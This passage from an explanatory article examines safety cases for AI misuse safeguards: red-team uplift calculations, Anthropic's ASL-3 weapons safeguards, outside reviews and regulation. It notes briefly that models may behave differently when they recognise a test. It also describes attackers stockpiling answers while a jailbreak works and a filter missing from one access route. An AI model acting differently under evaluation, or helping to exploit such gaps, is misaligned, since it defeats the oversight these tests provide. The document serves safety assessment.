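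Harm rises slowly because the attackers still have weeks of work to do. In the worked example, if the safeguards slow every stage equally, a four-week leak saves an attacker only four weeks, because they can use it to do work that would otherwise take eight.

But this assumes that attackers gain nothing by asking questions before they need the answers. Someone who collected all 60 answers on the first day of the leak could finish in 20 weeks, even if the developer fixed the fault the next morning. The same assumption affects the patching test. The hypothetical developer patches the deployed system every 24 hours, but patches the test system every 24 hours or after every three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first. If real attackers can use more than three answers a day, the safeguards in the test are stronger than the deployed ones.

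The researchers acknowledge that their method is hard to apply when a few requests are enough to do serious harm. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, AISI's summary of the work, mentions other ways to argue that a release is acceptable. A developer might show that the model is harmless even without safeguards, or help society withstand attacks, for example by strengthening critical infrastructure.

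### The claims that carry the argument

The calculation is only as good as the claims behind it. Four of them connect the red-team test to real attacks:

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The test requests represent what attackers need | Expert threat modelling, and misuse found by monitoring | A real case that needed a kind of help missing from the set |
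| The safeguards in the test are no stronger than the deployed ones | A comparison of settings, and a check of every product and access route | A route where the filter is weaker or absent |
| The red teamers are at least as able as real attackers | Positive controls, and a second test by independent experts | Outsiders who succeed where the red team failed |
| The model behaves the same in the test and in use | Replayed traffic, and measures of evaluation awareness | A model that refuses more often when it recognises a test |

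If each claim had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, there would be only a 66% chance that all four were true. If any claim were false, the developer would no longer have a sound argument that the assistant was safe, though the assistant might still be safe.

Clymer and colleagues' example relies entirely on expert assessment for the first claim. Misuse found by monitoring is a useful check, although it covers only attackers who were noticed.

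In the safety case, the developer hires red-team contractors with a record of evading safeguards, pays them a wage plus a bonus for success, and drops those who do much worse than the rest. None of them should own shares in the company, since they would then profit from a release. These precautions are sensible, but they don't prove that the team is good enough. Anthropic's bounty also paid well for success, but its participants missed universal jailbreaks that outside experts then found in one system.

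The fourth claim has become harder to support. In 2025 the researchers could argue that models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing, but in some evaluations models now remark on being tested much more often. For misuse, the developer needs to know whether the model treats a red teamer's request differently from a criminal's. A clean red-team result can't show this, because a model that had recognised the test would refuse just as a robust one would.

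### When evidence expires

Each piece of evidence describes a particular system facing particular users and attackers. When the system, its users or its attackers change, the developer has to work out which results still apply.

| Change | Results that may no longer hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Capability tests, red-team curves, replay results | The unguarded model's abilities, the full red-team exercise, behaviour on recent traffic |
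| Retrained classifier | Miss rate, attacker effort, refusals of honest users | Old jailbreaks, a new adaptive campaign, a shadow deployment |
| New tool | Structural claims, and limits on the damage from one successful attack | Every route to a forbidden action, and prompt injection through the tool's results |
| New user group | The set of requests, flag rates, assumptions about skill and patience | The threat model, and a sample of the new traffic |
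| Stronger automated attackers | Hours and queries per success | The red-team exercise with the new attack tools, then the uplift calculation |

The last change is easy to miss because the developer's system stays the same. If a new attack program cut the evasion time in the worked example from 400 hours to 100, an attacker would finish in 25 weeks instead of 40, and the added harm would rise from £13 million to £77 million. AISI's automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks, announced in February 2026, is a good reason to repeat any red-team exercise done before then.

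Replacing the model can invalidate a result even when the rules around the model stay the same. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) tested groups of three AI agents in a game where they had to contribute to a common fund, and compared five rules for who was eliminated if the fund fell short. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro, with an average of 9% of agents eliminated, but the least safe for Claude Haiku 4.5, with 58% eliminated. The game is highly simplified, but a developer who had chosen the rule using Gemini and then switched to Claude would have ended up with the least safe of the five rules.

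Some results stay valid for longer. Clymer and colleagues note that developers need to run the ban test only once for a given set of identity checks, so they wouldn't have to repeat it for a new model.

Developers can also state in advance how long an argument should last. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an argument that covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and future models within a specified scope. Setting such a scope is better than letting a safety case apply to every later model by default, provided somebody checks each new model against it.

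### Anthropic's argument for its weapons safeguards

Anthropic published an argument of this kind in May 2025, when it reported that its safeguards met its ASL-3 standard. Its safety policy required this stronger protection for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use weapons of mass destruction.

Unlike Clymer and colleagues, Anthropic did not calculate an expected harm. It said that nobody could yet make confident quantitative statements about the risk, and read the standard as requiring it to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in the way. This avoids false precision, but "significant" has no fixed meaning, so an outsider can't say what result would have shown that the safeguards were inadequate. The published version also leaves out the detailed threat models, so it is hard to check whether Anthropic chose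 the right paths.

The report acknowledges gaps in its evidence. The large public challenge had tested earlier classifiers for chemical weapons. The new classifiers in service were smaller and had a stricter limit on false alarms, so they might have been easier to beat. To compare them with the earlier system, Anthropic ran the new classifiers on successful attacks from an earlier bounty. The new classifiers blocked 98.3% of these attacks, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. This is encouraging, but the attacks were fixed, so the test didn't measure how well the new classifiers resist attackers who adapt to them.

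Anthropic also tested whether a working jailbreak would help a novice. It asked 24 people with scientific training but no experience in biology to plan how to acquire a dangerous virus. Eight had only internet search, eight also had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The unguarded group did significantly better than the other two, which had similar scores. The jailbreak group had an extra day because of technical problems, which makes its poor result more convincing.

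With eight people in each group, however, such a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.5 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks would weaken the model as much.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that attackers need help over weeks or months. Anthropic expects public universal jailbreaks to be available on at most 10–20% of days, or three to six days a month. That would seriously hinder someone who needs constant advice, but someone who can save up questions could largely work around it. Anthropic acknowledged that people might get a useful plan quickly and carry it out without further help. It said it had no confident view of how likely this was and left such threats out of its main analysis.

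The company promised to investigate any change that could materially weaken the argument and take corrective action within 30 days. It also said it would check whether the safeguards covered all its products. A later disclosure shows how hard that check is. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges.

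This shows that the safeguards were missing from one route for 11 months, though it doesn't mean that anyone got help with a weapon. No red team could have found the gap by attacking the public chatbot. Finding it required listing every route to the model and sending a test message through each one.

### The 2026 reports and their reviewers

In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a third version of its safety policy, which it says is meant to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It published its first Risk Report under the new policy the same month. That report covers several kinds of catastrophic risk, a wider scope than that of the ASL-3 report. A second Risk Report came out in August. By then, The Next Web notes, the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low".

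METR, an outside reviewer, examined the February report's section on AI carrying out research and development by itself, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from this was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report did not adequately support that claim, though the claim could still be true. METR (2026) also published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

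METR (2026) received an unredacted version of a separate report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. A reviewer who sees only the public text can check whether the argument is consistent, but not whether the redacted evidence supports it. Neither of these reviews covers the weapons classifiers, so they don't make up for the limits of the evidence in the ASL-3 report.

Who chooses the reviewer also matters. According to Anthropic's record of policy changes, since April 2026 the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to keep the company to its public mission, has been able to request an outside review and has had to approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has separate rules for how the company selects reviewers, what access they get and what a review should contain. But the trust had not requested a review of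 the August report, according to thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, which recommends that the trust do so next time.

### What laws and agreements require

Governments have begun to ask for some of this material, though not usually for a complete safety case. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes the European and Californian rules on safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they manage catastrophic risks. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the voluntary accord that six companies signed with US President Trump on 29 September 2026.

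| | What the company must provide | Who receives or checks it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | A framework that meets set criteria for risk management | The EU AI Office | Voluntary to sign, but a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act |
| California's SB-53 | A public framework, which also covers the company's internal use of its models | The public | Fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own framework |
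| US accord | Internal controls, and an internal team that checks them | An outside auditor and an independent committee of the board | Voluntary |

None of these sets a maximum miss rate or a minimum attacker effort. California's law holds companies to their own promises, so a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one. Stelling and colleagues add that what would count as a violation is still legally unclear.

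One study scored 12 AI companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Without such a limit, a developer can't show that the harm it estimates is low enough. Seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit. The study assessed only written frameworks, so a company's actual practice may be better or worse. Some frameworks have also changed since.

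The US accord could fill part of this gap, because its auditor is supposed to assess whether a company's controls are working. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, says the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. They also promised to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and to aim for a board review by then.

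*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish. The deadline for hiring them is also a month before the deadline for the standards. An auditor could meet the accord's broad description by reading the company's procedures and confirming that staff follow them. Checking that the controls stop attacks would take much more, including new attacks by an independent team, planted attacks to test the monitoring, and access to the unguarded model as a positive control.

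### The danger of paper safety

Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that only gives official approval to a decision someone has already made. Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety assurance, think safety cases for advanced AI could become paper safety. In their view, these cases tend to rest on the fact that nobody found a serious problem just before release. By contrast, an aircraft engine is safe mainly because of decisions its engineers made throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety.

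The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a more basic objection. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead. Someone who has to write a document concluding that a system is safe may look less hard for reasons to think it isn't. In the worked example, a developer eager to release the assistant could assume an average patience of 10 weeks instead of 12, and no test result would contradict that choice.

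Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of gathering evidence. They say developers should start it before they build the system, use it to identify hazards and change the design, and keep revising it until they retire the system. This answers the complaint about last-minute paperwork well, but it addresses the problem of motive less well, because the company still selects the evidence and writes the argument.

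One possible remedy is a risk case, in which someone argues as strongly as possible that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical because British defence authorities considered and rejected risk cases. A critical reviewer can serve much of the same purpose if the developer has to state every assumption. Readers of the worked example can ask where the 10-week figure came from and recalculate the result with 12 weeks. If the developer had published only the red team's 320 hours, readers would not have known that the decision depended on patience.
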